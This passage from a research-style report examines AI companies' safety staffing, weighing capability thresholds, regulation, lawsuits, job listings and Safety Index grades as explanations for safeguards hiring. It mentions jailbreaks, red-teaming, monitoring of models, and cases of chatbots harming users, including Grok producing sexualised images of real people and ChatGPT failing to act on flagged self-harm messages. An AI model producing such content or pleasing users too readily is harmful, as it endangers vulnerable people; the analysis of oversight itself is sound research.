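Almost all the protection for open models has to come before release. Staff can filter the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, test it, and decide whether to publish it. Users can train the refusals away, so the tests and the decision are the main protections. A threshold policy at a company that releases open models is mostly a rule about when not to publish, and enforcing it takes evaluators and an executive willing to listen to them. The company has little reason to hire ten people to improve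 classifiers or a team to answer alerts at night.

Google faces the same limits with its Gemma models, whose weights it publishes. For Gemma 2, the alignment team ran the dangerous-capability tests and reported the results. This suggests the difference between Google's and Meta's staffing is related to their products as well as to how much each company cares about safety. Meta also runs its own AI services, where it could use the same protections as Anthropic.

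Because testing matters so much for open models, thin reporting on it is a bigger problem for them than for hosted ones. Fortune reported in 2025 that AI safety experts had criticised Meta's model card for Llama 4, which was about as short and sparse as Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google later published 25 pages on Gemini 3 Pro. Meta may have done more testing than its card described, but outsiders had no good way to tell.

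Much of what outsiders know about safety staffing at OpenAI comes from former employees. Former Meta employees are less free to speak. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta actively enforces a non-disparagement agreement and suppresses dissent in other ways. The lack of public complaints about diversion at Meta is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

### xAI's tests and its missing team

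xAI does test its models. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a refusal test covering twelve kinds of serious crime, including cyberattacks, critical infrastructure sabotage and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also reports how capable the model is in weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, which the company assessed under its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework.

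The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that there was "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. It also found no tests of AI research ability, and no procedure linking a crossed threshold to the decision to release a model, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI can publish test results without many safety staff, since a few engineers can run an automated set of questions, but red-teaming, reviewing flagged accounts and fixing jailbreaks take far more people.

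The institute's finding covers public evidence up to 3 June 2026, and xAI did not answer its survey, so the institute could have missed a team that published nothing. But a company with a strong team usually wants customers and regulators to know about it, so the most likely explanation is that xAI's team is small.

The clearest case of xAI adding safeguards followed a public outcry, not a capability threshold. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X got Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The company already had a rule against the worst of these images, since child sexual abuse material was first on the list of crimes in the 2025 refusal test. It evidently had not built enough protection around the image tool to enforce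 that rule.

### What a threshold needs besides being written down

The table puts the three companies beside Anthropic and OpenAI. The entries on nearness to a threshold refer to 2025.

| | Model near a threshold | How people get the models | Public evidence on staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Hosted | A ten-person safeguards research team in early 2025, with a larger organisation around it |
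| OpenAI | Yes | Mostly hosted | More than 80 people in Safety Systems in late 2024, not all working on severe risks |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Mostly hosted, plus the open Gemma models | 30 to 50 people on AGI safety in 2024; many other teams involved by 2026 |
| Meta | Unclear | Open Llama models and hosted services | Very little |
| xAI | Probably | Mostly hosted | No sign of a substantial team |

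Safeguards staffing seems to depend partly on whether a model is approaching a threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all did their heaviest safeguards work shortly before or after a model came close, and companies have no deadline to prepare for a threshold that no model will reach for years. Staffing also depends on whether the company hosts the model, because a company has little use for monitoring staff if it can't see the conversations.

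xAI appears to have had both. It had a written policy and a hosted chatbot, and by the summer of 2025 its biology results looked much like those of the other leading developers. If the institute is right about its staff, something else was missing. The obvious candidate is people inside the company with the standing to make the policy count. At Google, a safety team that had existed for eight years wrote the framework and got the rest of the company to accept it. At Anthropic, an executive held regular meetings to keep the departments working on jailbreaks together. xAI signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, under which it had to publish a framework, so it could have written one without anybody inside pressing for it.

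This explanation is somewhat circular. Outsiders judge how seriously a company takes its policy largely by its staff and safeguards, so seriousness can't explain them very well. Independent evidence would help, such as a release that a company delayed because of its policy, or minutes of meetings where its leaders argued about a release.

Companies may also staff safeguards work for reasons other than a published threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have no published framework, but Alibaba Cloud has a safety strategy that involves both its model developers and its security team, and Z.ai has some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents. These efforts may be much smaller than Anthropic's, and the institute thinks Chinese regulation accounts for most of what it found.

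Five companies are far too few to separate the explanations. Four yes-or-no conditions (a written policy, a model near the threshold, a hosted service and committed staff) have 16 possible combinations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share one, xAI seems to have another, and Meta is hard to place. All five have a written policy, so comparing them can't show what would have happened without one. They also hire one another's staff and read one another's research, so they aren't independent cases. A developer that switched from open weights to a hosted service would provide a better test, because classifiers would become far more useful while its policy and most of its staff stayed the same. If it then hired people to build classifiers, the hosted service would be the likely reason.

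## Other reasons to hire: law, lawsuits and everyday abuse

Between 2024 and 2026, several new pressures besides capability thresholds could have led AI companies to hire safeguards staff. The European Union and California passed laws on frontier models, families sued OpenAI over suicides, and criminals began using chatbots. The simplest way to test whether a law or lawsuit prompted hiring is to compare dates, because hiring that came before either can't have been a response to it, although a company may hire early for a law it expects.

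### What European and Californian law requires

The EU's AI Act includes rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. Companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice or by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The rules have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model, order a recall, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

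The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to the most capable models and concentrates on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and large-scale manipulation. Measure 8.2 requires a signatory's management to ensure that the people responsible for managing these risks have appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. The measure sets no minimum, so a company with ten people doing this work can argue that ten is appropriate, and a regulator would have to show otherwise.

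Another part of the chapter may do more to create jobs. Signatories accept that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Once Anthropic has published a weapons classifier that adds about 1% to running costs, a rival selling in Europe will find it harder to defend a much weaker filter. Dave Orr's argument for joining Anthropic was that good safeguards there push other companies to improve, and the Code adds some legal pressure to do so.

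xAI offers a rough test of the staffing measure. It signed the safety chapter in the summer of 2025, while Meta refused to sign the Code at all. Nearly a year later the Future of Life Institute still found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The institute's evidence stopped two months before enforcement began, so the Code may have had more effect since. Until then, at least, a promise about resources that nobody could enforce had not produced a team that outsiders could see.

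California's governor approved *SB 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. Most of it took effect on 1 January 2026 and the rest follows on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework for their frontier models. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using those models internally (CalMatters, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also lists requirements for transparency reports, critical safety incident reports and whistleblower protections.

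All of this takes staff, mostly lawyers, policy people and evaluators, but the law sets no staffing level. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In July 2026 Anthropic was offering at least $245,000 a year to analysts who enforce its rules on weapons, so that would pay about four of them for a year. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is unlikely to hire a team to avoid a fine of that size, but it may well hire one to avoid a public finding that it misled the state about safety.

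Both sets of rules also build on capability thresholds. SB 53 requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, and the EU Code requires signatories to define similar risk tiers. So by 2026, a company that hired people to meet its own threshold was often also hiring them to comply with the law, and no one could separate the two motives using staffing figures.

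Anthropic's cyber safeguards grew in 2026 after its rewritten scaling policy had dropped cyber operations, but the company still had a written commitment on cyber in another document. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that on 19 December 2025 Anthropic became the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, and that the plan covered cyberattacks. The growth is therefore weaker evidence that the company would do such work without a written requirement.

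Law does not seem to have been the main cause of the early growth. Anthropic's researchers were building classifiers in 2024, and the company activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, two months before the EU published the Code. OpenAI's Safety Systems team had passed 80 people by November 2024. The companies could have been preparing for regulation, since the AI Act had been in force since August 2024 and California's legislature passed a stricter bill that month, which the governor vetoed. But Mrinank Sharma's team, Holden Karnofsky and Orr all gave Anthropic's own policy as the reason for the company's work. Law probably matters more from now on, because it is awkward for a company to cut teams it has described to a regulator.

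### The suicide lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam, who was 16, had killed himself that April after months of talking to ChatGPT about suicide. According to their complaint, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and nobody intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility. If the complaint is right about the flags, the software detected the risk, but OpenAI lacked a person or a rule for responding to it.

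OpenAI acknowledged on the day of the suit that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. On 29 September it introduced parental controls. When its software detects that a teenager may be in danger, a small team of trained staff reviews the case and can contact the parents. No threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required this team. Seven more lawsuits followed on 6 November, four of them over suicides. When Sam Altman announced the opening for a Head of Preparedness that December, he mentioned mental health as well as computer security.

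The amount of work is potentially very large. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week.

If staff reviewed one in a hundred of these cases for ten minutes each, the work would take 2,000 hours a week, or 50 people working full time. The review rate and the time per case are invented, and OpenAI automates most of the response. Still, a company could easily need more reviewers for this than for biology, where very few users have any dangerous intent.

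Some of the response was research. OpenAI retrained its default model to handle distress better, with advice from more than 170 mental-health experts. Changing how a model behaves over a long, emotional conversation is closer to alignment research than reviewing flagged messages is. If user harm diverted anyone from oversight research, it was probably to do this retraining, but OpenAI hasn't said who did it or what they had been working on.

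A year after the first suit, OpenAI's careers page listed openings for a software engineer on "Youth Well-Being" and for a product manager and a designer on products for young people. By April 2026, Anthropic, which does not allow under-18s to use Claude, was advertising for a policy manager on age-appropriate design, according to its *Join our team* page. The lawsuits could explain this hiring, but so could new rules on children's use of chatbots.

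The lawsuits don't explain the earlier growth. When the Raines sued, Safety Systems had had more than 80 people for at least nine months, and OpenAI had already released ChatGPT agent with its full set of biology safeguards. The lawsuits are a good explanation for part of what OpenAI added afterwards.

### More users, more abuse

Growth in users fits the timing of the hiring better than law or lawsuits do. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. If the share of users who are scammers stays the same, the company has eight times as many scammers to find, regardless of its thresholds for weapons. Better software can handle some of the extra work, as Anthropic's cheaper classifiers did for weapons questions. Fraud detection is harder to automate because a scammer's request for a polite email asking for payment looks the same as an honest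 one, so somebody has to look at the account behind it.

The companies' threat reports on misuse they have stopped give some idea of its range. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including influence operations, scams and hacking groups. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Anthropic's policy had no formal capability threshold for hacking, but someone still had to investigate the case.

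However, these reports are poor evidence that abuse caused the hiring. A company with more investigators finds more abuse, so a growing list of cases could just as easily be a result of a larger team as a reason for one. User numbers don't have this problem, because hiring investigators doesn't bring in customers.

### Fifteen job listings

Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic had 32 openings for people to prevent harms ranging from nuclear weapons to financial scams. The company told Axios that it already employed hundreds of people dedicated to safety. A spokesperson explained the openings by saying that keeping models from giving out harmful information was "central to responsible development". That statement is consistent with any of the explanations for the hiring.

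The listings are more informative, and the table sorts 15 of them by the risk they serve. Eleven are Anthropic's openings for enforcement analysts in July 2026, most of which appear on Inference Jobs' vacancies page, *Safeguards (Trust & Safety) Jobs*. The other four are all the openings as of September 2026 in OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team, which looks for misuse of the company's products. Threshold risks here are biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and serious hacking.

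| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold risks | Biological harms; chemical and explosives harms; radiological and nuclear harms; cyber harm | Cyber red-team specialist | 5 |
| Other risks | Child safety; age-appropriate design; integrity and authenticity; account takeover and credential abuse | Child safety enforcement specialist | 5 |
| Both, or unclear | Access controls and identity; ban evasion and recidivism; safety evaluations | Quantitative intelligence analyst; engineer for the team's software | 5 |

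The split is even, but it depends on how the jobs in the last row are counted. An analyst who catches banned users opening new accounts, for example, may stop both would-be poisoners and scammers. If all five jobs in that row served threshold risks, those risks would account for ten of the 15 jobs, and if none did, for five. Threshold risks therefore account for between a third and two-thirds of this kind of hiring in the sample.

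The share of openings tied to threshold risks varies by team. In September 2026 OpenAI's Trust and Safety team also had 15 openings, and only two of them, both on cyber operations, clearly concerned a threshold risk. Four were about advertising, three were about OpenAI's planned consumer devices, and six were about user safety in general. New products create safeguards jobs too, since OpenAI did not need to police advertisers until it sold advertisements. At Anthropic, the Safeguards section of the April 2026 jobs page had 20 openings, of which six concerned biology, chemistry or hacking, five concerned other harms such as fraud and exploitation, and nine were for engineers and other staff who could work on either.

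In research, by contrast, OpenAI's Safety Systems team had 12 openings in September, including posts on frontier cyber risks, mitigations for frontier risks and self-improving AI, and none of the titles mentioned fraud, advertising or children. The same team was recruiting for oversight and interpretability. So the everyday abuse jobs were mostly in operations and took nobody from oversight research, while work on threshold risks competed for researchers. Counting all safeguards jobs together would exaggerate how many researchers threshold work might divert from oversight, because many of those jobs involve neither thresholds nor research.

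Anthropic probably planned the analyst jobs together. It first published the listing for *Integrity & Authenticity* (2026) on the evening of 10 July, *Cyber Harm* (2026) three minutes later and *Child Safety* (2026) about half an hour after that. The child safety post pays the same as the *Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026) post, $245,000 to $285,000. Anthropic seems to have been staffing a whole enforcement department, with weapons as one speciality among several. The EU's enforcement powers, which began about three weeks later, probably don't explain the hiring, because child safety and stolen accounts are not among the main risks in the Code's safety chapter, and a company that wanted analysts in place by August would have started earlier.

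Sorting jobs by risk also doesn't show why a company created them. In Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Bio Harms*, the analyst enforces the Usage Policy, which applies to all customers. Anthropic would presumably ban help with bioweapons even if it had never written a threshold, and would need somebody to enforce the ban. The jobs in the table's first row are consistent with a threshold having caused the hiring, but they don't prove that it did.

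A few listings are harder to explain without a capability threshold. OpenAI has advertised for an *Abuse Investigator (AI Self-Improvement Risk)*. Self-improvement is one of the three capabilities in its Preparedness Framework, and it's hard to see how fraud or a lawsuit would lead a company to look for someone to investigate that kind of abuse. In May 2026, three months after releasing its first model rated High for cybersecurity, OpenAI advertised a job in Safety Systems called *Model Policy, Frontier Cyber Risk* (2026). Neither job was still listed in September, so OpenAI may have filled them or changed its mind.

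A job advertisement doesn't show that anyone was hired, and a long-running one is particularly hard to interpret. Anthropic first published *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025) in October 2025 and still had it up in August 2026. It could have been one vacancy that no suitable candidate wanted, or a standing listing through which Anthropic had hired a dozen people. An OpenAI listing for a data scientist covers several teams and describes work ranging from misalignment to fraud to protecting vulnerable users, so the person hired could belong in any row of the table.

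Some of this demand predates OpenAI's capability thresholds. According to FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, which tracks how long jobs stay open, the company's oldest listing in August 2026 was for a researcher on robustness and safety training. It had been open for 3.2 years, since about June 2023, roughly six months before OpenAI published its first thresholds.

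## What outside counts and ratings show

Job advertisements show whom a company hopes to hire. Outsiders have also tried to count the safety staff it already employs, but their totals for a single company can differ more than tenfold, mostly because they define safety workers differently. None of these counts tracks moves from oversight research into safeguards. One survey asked for numbers that would come close to showing this, but received almost none.

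### The survey question about staff

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, which it publishes twice a year. As part of a questionnaire in April 2026, it asked nine developers for the name, purpose and approximate size, in FTE technical staff, of each team working mainly on technical AI safety. It also asked them to separate "immediate product safety", such as jailbreak prevention and safety classifiers, from forward-looking research, such as interpretability. Full answers would have shown how each company divided its technical staff between the two.

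Five companies returned the survey, and they answered this question as follows:

- OpenAI named Safety Systems, under Johannes Heidecke, and Alignment, under Mia Glaese, and listed eight subteams and projects, including Preparedness and "Safety oversight & control". It gave no numbers and did not say which were product safety.
- Anthropic named its alignment science, interpretability, frontier red-teaming and safeguards teams "and more", also without numbers.
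- Meta named a preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team and an AI security team, without numbers.
- Google DeepMind answered other parts of the survey, but the institute prints no answer from it here.
- Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported "10+" technical staff in a Safety Center that works on product safety, including jailbreak prevention and classifiers.

Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond at all, although xAI had done so in 2025.

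The only figure for safeguards staff came from Z.ai, which has no published safety framework. Z.ai reported about ten people, roughly the size of the research team that Anthropic announced in early 2025.

OpenAI's answer went out of date almost at once, because it reorganised its safety staff in July, the month the institute published the survey.

Even complete answers would have missed some diversion, because the institute asked companies to count each person once, under their main team. Suppose 20 alignment researchers spend two days a week building classifiers. The work they have given up comes to

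20 × 0.4 = 8 FTE,

but the company would still correctly report 20 alignment researchers. This is a real problem for Anthropic, where the classifier project probably began inside the alignment team. A better question would ask how people spent their time.

The institute also asked how far each company had implemented its safety framework. Google DeepMind chose "fully implemented", Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented", and OpenAI said implementation was still in progress. These answers are a poor guide to staffing. OpenAI has one of the largest known safety staffs but reported the least progress of the four, while Meta, whose staffing is largely unknown, rated itself higher. The answers can also reflect how much each company promised, since a framework with fewer commitments can take less time to implement.

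### Two hundred people at OpenAI

The best-sourced total for a single company comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which was at trial in May 2026. Zico Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Hayden Field, *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, The Verge). His count included Safety Systems, Preparedness, an Alignment team that helps train models to follow human values, a Model Policy team that writes OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, and other teams that work on investigations.

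Kolter's total covers deployment safeguards, threshold work and at least some oversight research, with no breakdown. It might therefore have stayed the same if OpenAI had moved 30 people from Alignment to Safety Systems.

Lilian Weng counted 80 or more people in November 2024, but only in Safety Systems. Without 2024 figures for the other four groups, comparing her count with the 200 doesn't show how much the safety staff grew.

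Kolter gave his figure in court, which makes a careless number less likely. But he chairs the board's safety panel and doesn't manage these teams. He presumably got the figure from the company's managers, who would have decided which teams counted as safety. In November, Fortune (2025) reported that one of OpenAI's sharpest critics was "cautiously optimistic" about the panel, particularly if it managed to hire staff.

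### Olson's 373

In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson (2026) gave what she called a rough estimate of the number of safety staff at several AI companies. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, gives her total as about 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

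According to Mentat, Olson did not disclose how she counted or define a safety role. Her total could include alignment researchers, red-teamers, policy staff and people who ban scammers, or leave some of them out. Mentat also points out that the company figures behind the average range from about 200 people at OpenAI to a reported two or three at xAI.

Those two figures allow a rough check. If they are part of Olson's total, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together had about

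373 − 200 − 3 = 170.

But in July 2026 Anthropic said it already employed hundreds of people dedicated to safety, which means at least 200. It might have hired very quickly between March and July, but more likely it was counting people Olson left out, such as the analysts who enforce its usage policy.

Olson complained that companies spend far more on making models powerful than on making them safe. She may well be right, since even if the true number of safety staff were twice her count, they would make up about 7% of the total. Her 3.4% share doesn't measure diversion, because moving a researcher from oversight to classifiers leaves it unchanged. The share can also fall without anyone leaving safety work. Mentat notes a report, three days after the column, that OpenAI planned to nearly double its headcount in 2026. If it did and kept 200 safety staff, their share would nearly halve.

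### Counting the whole field

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* covers research institutes, universities and charities as well as companies. McAleese estimated that about 600 FTEs were working on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022, and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy. He found organisations using an AI research tool, then looked at their websites, LinkedIn and publications. He described his final number for each organisation as an intuitive guess.

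McAleese's company estimates are 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. When a reader expressed surprise at how low the first two were, he replied that he had based them on the companies' research agendas and output, counting teams that worked full time on technical safety or interpretability. He agreed that he could be underestimating, since the companies were growing fast and many other staff might work on safety some of the time.

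The challenge seems fair for Google DeepMind. McAleese's count for 2025 is 30, but a member of the company's alignment team had already put the count at 30 to 50 in August 2024, and the team was growing by more than a third a year.

| | McAleese's estimate of technical safety FTEs, 2025 | Another figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | "Hundreds" dedicated to safety | The company, July 2026 |
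| Google DeepMind | 30 | 30 to 50 on AGI safety | A team member, August 2024 |
| OpenAI | 15 | About 200 on safety | Kolter, 2026 |
| Meta | 5 | None | |
| xAI | Not listed | Two or three | Mentat |
| Z.ai | Not listed | 10 or more on product safety | The company, 2026 |

The OpenAI figures differ by a factor of 13. McAleese's 15 is close to the roughly 16 AGI safety staff who Daniel Kokotajlo thought remained in August 2024. Both were counting a particular kind of researcher, while Kolter counted staff by department. If McAleese's and Kolter's figures are both roughly right, fewer than one in ten of OpenAI's safety staff did the kind of work McAleese was counting. But the two figures are a year apart, and McAleese may have missed many people, so the true proportion could easily be several times higher.

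The total is also a useful check on Oliver Habryka's claim that almost half of the field's safety talent works at Anthropic. By McAleese's count, Anthropic has 40 of the 600 people, or about 7%. Even if McAleese missed three out of every four people at Anthropic and nobody elsewhere, its share would be 160 out of 720, or 22%. Habryka was talking about talent, which may not be spread evenly, but it would have to be spread very unevenly for his claim to hold.

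A company's loss of oversight research matters less if the work continues elsewhere, and McAleese's count gives some evidence of whether it did. Technical safety staff roughly doubled in three years, and much of that growth came at new organisations outside the big companies. But McAleese put scalable oversight in the same miscellaneous category as adversarial robustness and jailbreaks, so a researcher who gave up debate experiments to build misuse classifiers could have stayed in that category.

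### Open roles at the companies

In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) counted open roles at frontier AI companies in early March 2026. Over the previous year, the share of openings in sales and related work had risen from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

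Denain and Hutcheson had no separate category for safety. A scalable oversight researcher would presumably appear under research, and someone who reviews flagged accounts under another category. They also warn that a team with many openings could be large and growing or brand new.

Their figures do give a sense of scale. OpenAI's 21 openings for its chip project were 3% of its listings, so it had about 700 in all. Research would then account for about 50 of them and sales for nearly 200. In September, OpenAI's Safety Systems, Trust and Safety, and investigations teams had 12, 15 and 4 openings. If OpenAI still had about 700 listings by then, those teams made up

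31 / 700 ≈ 4.4%.

That is close to Olson's 3.4% of existing staff, but the match could be a coincidence. The September total may have been quite different, and the 4.4% leaves out OpenAI's Alignment team.

The growth in sales jobs took few people from oversight research, because the two require different skills. It could still limit research if companies spent money on sales that would otherwise have gone to research. The job postings don't show how companies divide their budgets.

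xAI's listings are revealing for another reason. It had 27 openings for people to work on human data, the labelling and rating of examples for training, which its rivals mostly outsource. A company that can advertise 27 jobs of one kind could presumably afford more than two or three safety staff if it wanted them.

### Counting papers

Published research is the most promising public measure of where researchers' time goes, because papers have dates, topics and named authors. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, mapped the topics of safety research published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The mapping came out before either of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers papers, so it could serve as a baseline, but measuring diversion of researchers' time would require a second count covering 2025 and 2026 with the same definitions.

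The Future of Life Institute also tracks publications, using an indicator in its index that covers research relevant to extreme risks. The indicator is based on Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, which he last updated in September 2025, and papers the institute added. It groups scalable oversight, interpretability and dangerous-capability evaluations together, so a company could replace every debate paper with an evaluation paper and look just as productive.

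Counting by topic would have its own difficulties. Suppose a company publishes ten oversight papers with four authors each and one classifier paper with 40 authors, roughly the size of Anthropic's team in 2025. Safeguards make up

1 / 11 ≈ 9%

of the papers, but 40 of the 80 authorships, or 50%. The share of researchers' time is probably somewhere between the two, because some of the 40 authors will have contributed only a few days. Most of the authors of a big engineering paper may never have been candidates for oversight research anyway.

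Papers also appear late, like Google DeepMind's recent debate experiments, or not at all, since a company may not disclose a classifier to avoid helping attackers. Tracking individual authors, such as Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and Jerry Wei at Anthropic, avoids some of these problems. Tracking every safety author at three companies would be tedious but feasible, and would directly test whether safeguards teams drew on oversight researchers.

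### The AI Safety Index grades

For the summer 2026 index, seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and David Krueger of the University of Montreal, graded nine companies in six domains. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain, and not every reviewer graded every domain. The Future of Life Institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain and then averaged the domain grades. Grades run from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0).

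| | Overall, summer 2025 | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Current harms, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) | D- | F |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) | C- | F |
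| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- (0.87) | C- | F |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) | D- | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | F |

The institute gives OpenAI a C+ in one passage, but OpenAI's score of 2.28 is a C, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports a C.

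Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all did better on current harms than on existential safety, which is about controlling future systems. This could look like the result of putting safeguards ahead of oversight research. At Anthropic the gap is

2.7 − 1.3 = 1.4 grade points,

and at OpenAI it is 0.7. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have a gap of 1.7 points, larger than Anthropic's, and neither has published any capability thresholds. Companies evidently do better on today's problems than on future ones whether or not they have made if-then commitments.

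The two domains also don't correspond to safeguards and oversight. Current harms covers safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, military use and serious incidents. xAI failed this domain largely because of Grok's sexualised images, and the lawsuit over Adam Raine's suicide counted against OpenAI. Existential safety covers published safety research and the monitoring of models inside the company, which is often safeguards work. Moving a researcher from debate to internal monitoring might therefore lower one part of the existential safety grade and raise another.

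The trend gives little support to the idea that classifier work diverted effort from oversight research. The Independent reported that no company scored above a D on existential safety in the winter 2025 edition, and Fortune (2025) quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, saying that reviewers found the lack of plans "jarring". By summer 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had reached D+. If classifier work had badly weakened their oversight research, one might expect their grades to have fallen. However, the panel changed slightly between editions, and a research record built up over years would take a while to fade. According to the institute, the top three scored above the rest in this domain only because of their research and their support for outside researchers, since reviewers found that none had an explicit safety strategy.

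The index also depends on what companies publish. The institute says it can't independently verify their claims and often can't tell poor disclosure from poor safety. Information sharing is one of the six domains, and Anthropic got its highest grade there, a B+, so part of its lead comes from disclosing more.

### What the panel thought of Constitutional Classifiers

The institute lists Anthropic's classifiers among several constructive attempts at existential safety, along with OpenAI's call for international governance, Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments and Meta's provisions on losing control of a model. It reports that panellists judged these attempts "entirely inadequate".

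The fuller discussion attributes the criticism to one reviewer, who called Anthropic's mitigation plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". It isn't clear how many of the seven reviewers shared this view, or whether the comment was about the classifiers. The reviewers were also judging whether companies could keep control of AI systems much stronger than today's. A classifier that blocked every question about bioweapons would still be inadequate by that standard. The comment therefore doesn't conflict with Anthropic's red-teaming results, which were about misuse.

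Several reviewers on the panel were also unhappy with oversight research as an alternative to safeguards work. One rejected interpretability as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention" and because it looks inside the model and ignores how people use it. Another doubted that alignment should be the main strategy, arguing that the biggest harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, came from models that pleased or obeyed users too readily. Reviewers made similar criticisms of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

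The institute advised Anthropic to treat prevention as seriously as interpretability and detection. Anthropic could take this as support for its safeguards work, since a misuse classifier that stops an answer before the user sees it is a kind of prevention. But the panel might equally have meant not building dangerous systems, because it also wanted the company to restore its old commitment to pause.

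### Whether anyone rated the change in staffing

None of the index's 37 indicators measures how many people a company has on safeguards or on oversight research, or tracks moves between the two. Reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly higher framework grades for having dedicated safety teams, and the institute told xAI to build a substantial one. It also praised OpenAI's regular reports on the misuse it had stopped. These judgments concern safeguards and whether a company has safety staff at all. Olson's column treats safety as a whole, comparing it with the rest of the company.

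The companies' weaker promises got far more attention. Reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of backing away from pledges to pause, and one said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel judged whether companies would keep their promises but didn't ask how many researchers it had taken to keep them.

A shift in staff would hardly show in the grades anyway. Published safety research is one of four indicators in the existential safety domain, which is one of six domains. If reviewers weighted the four equally and a company's research fell by a full grade point, its overall score would drop by

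1 × ¼ × ⅙ ≈ 0.04.

OpenAI's overall score rose by 0.18 between the summers of 2025 and 2026, more than four times as much.
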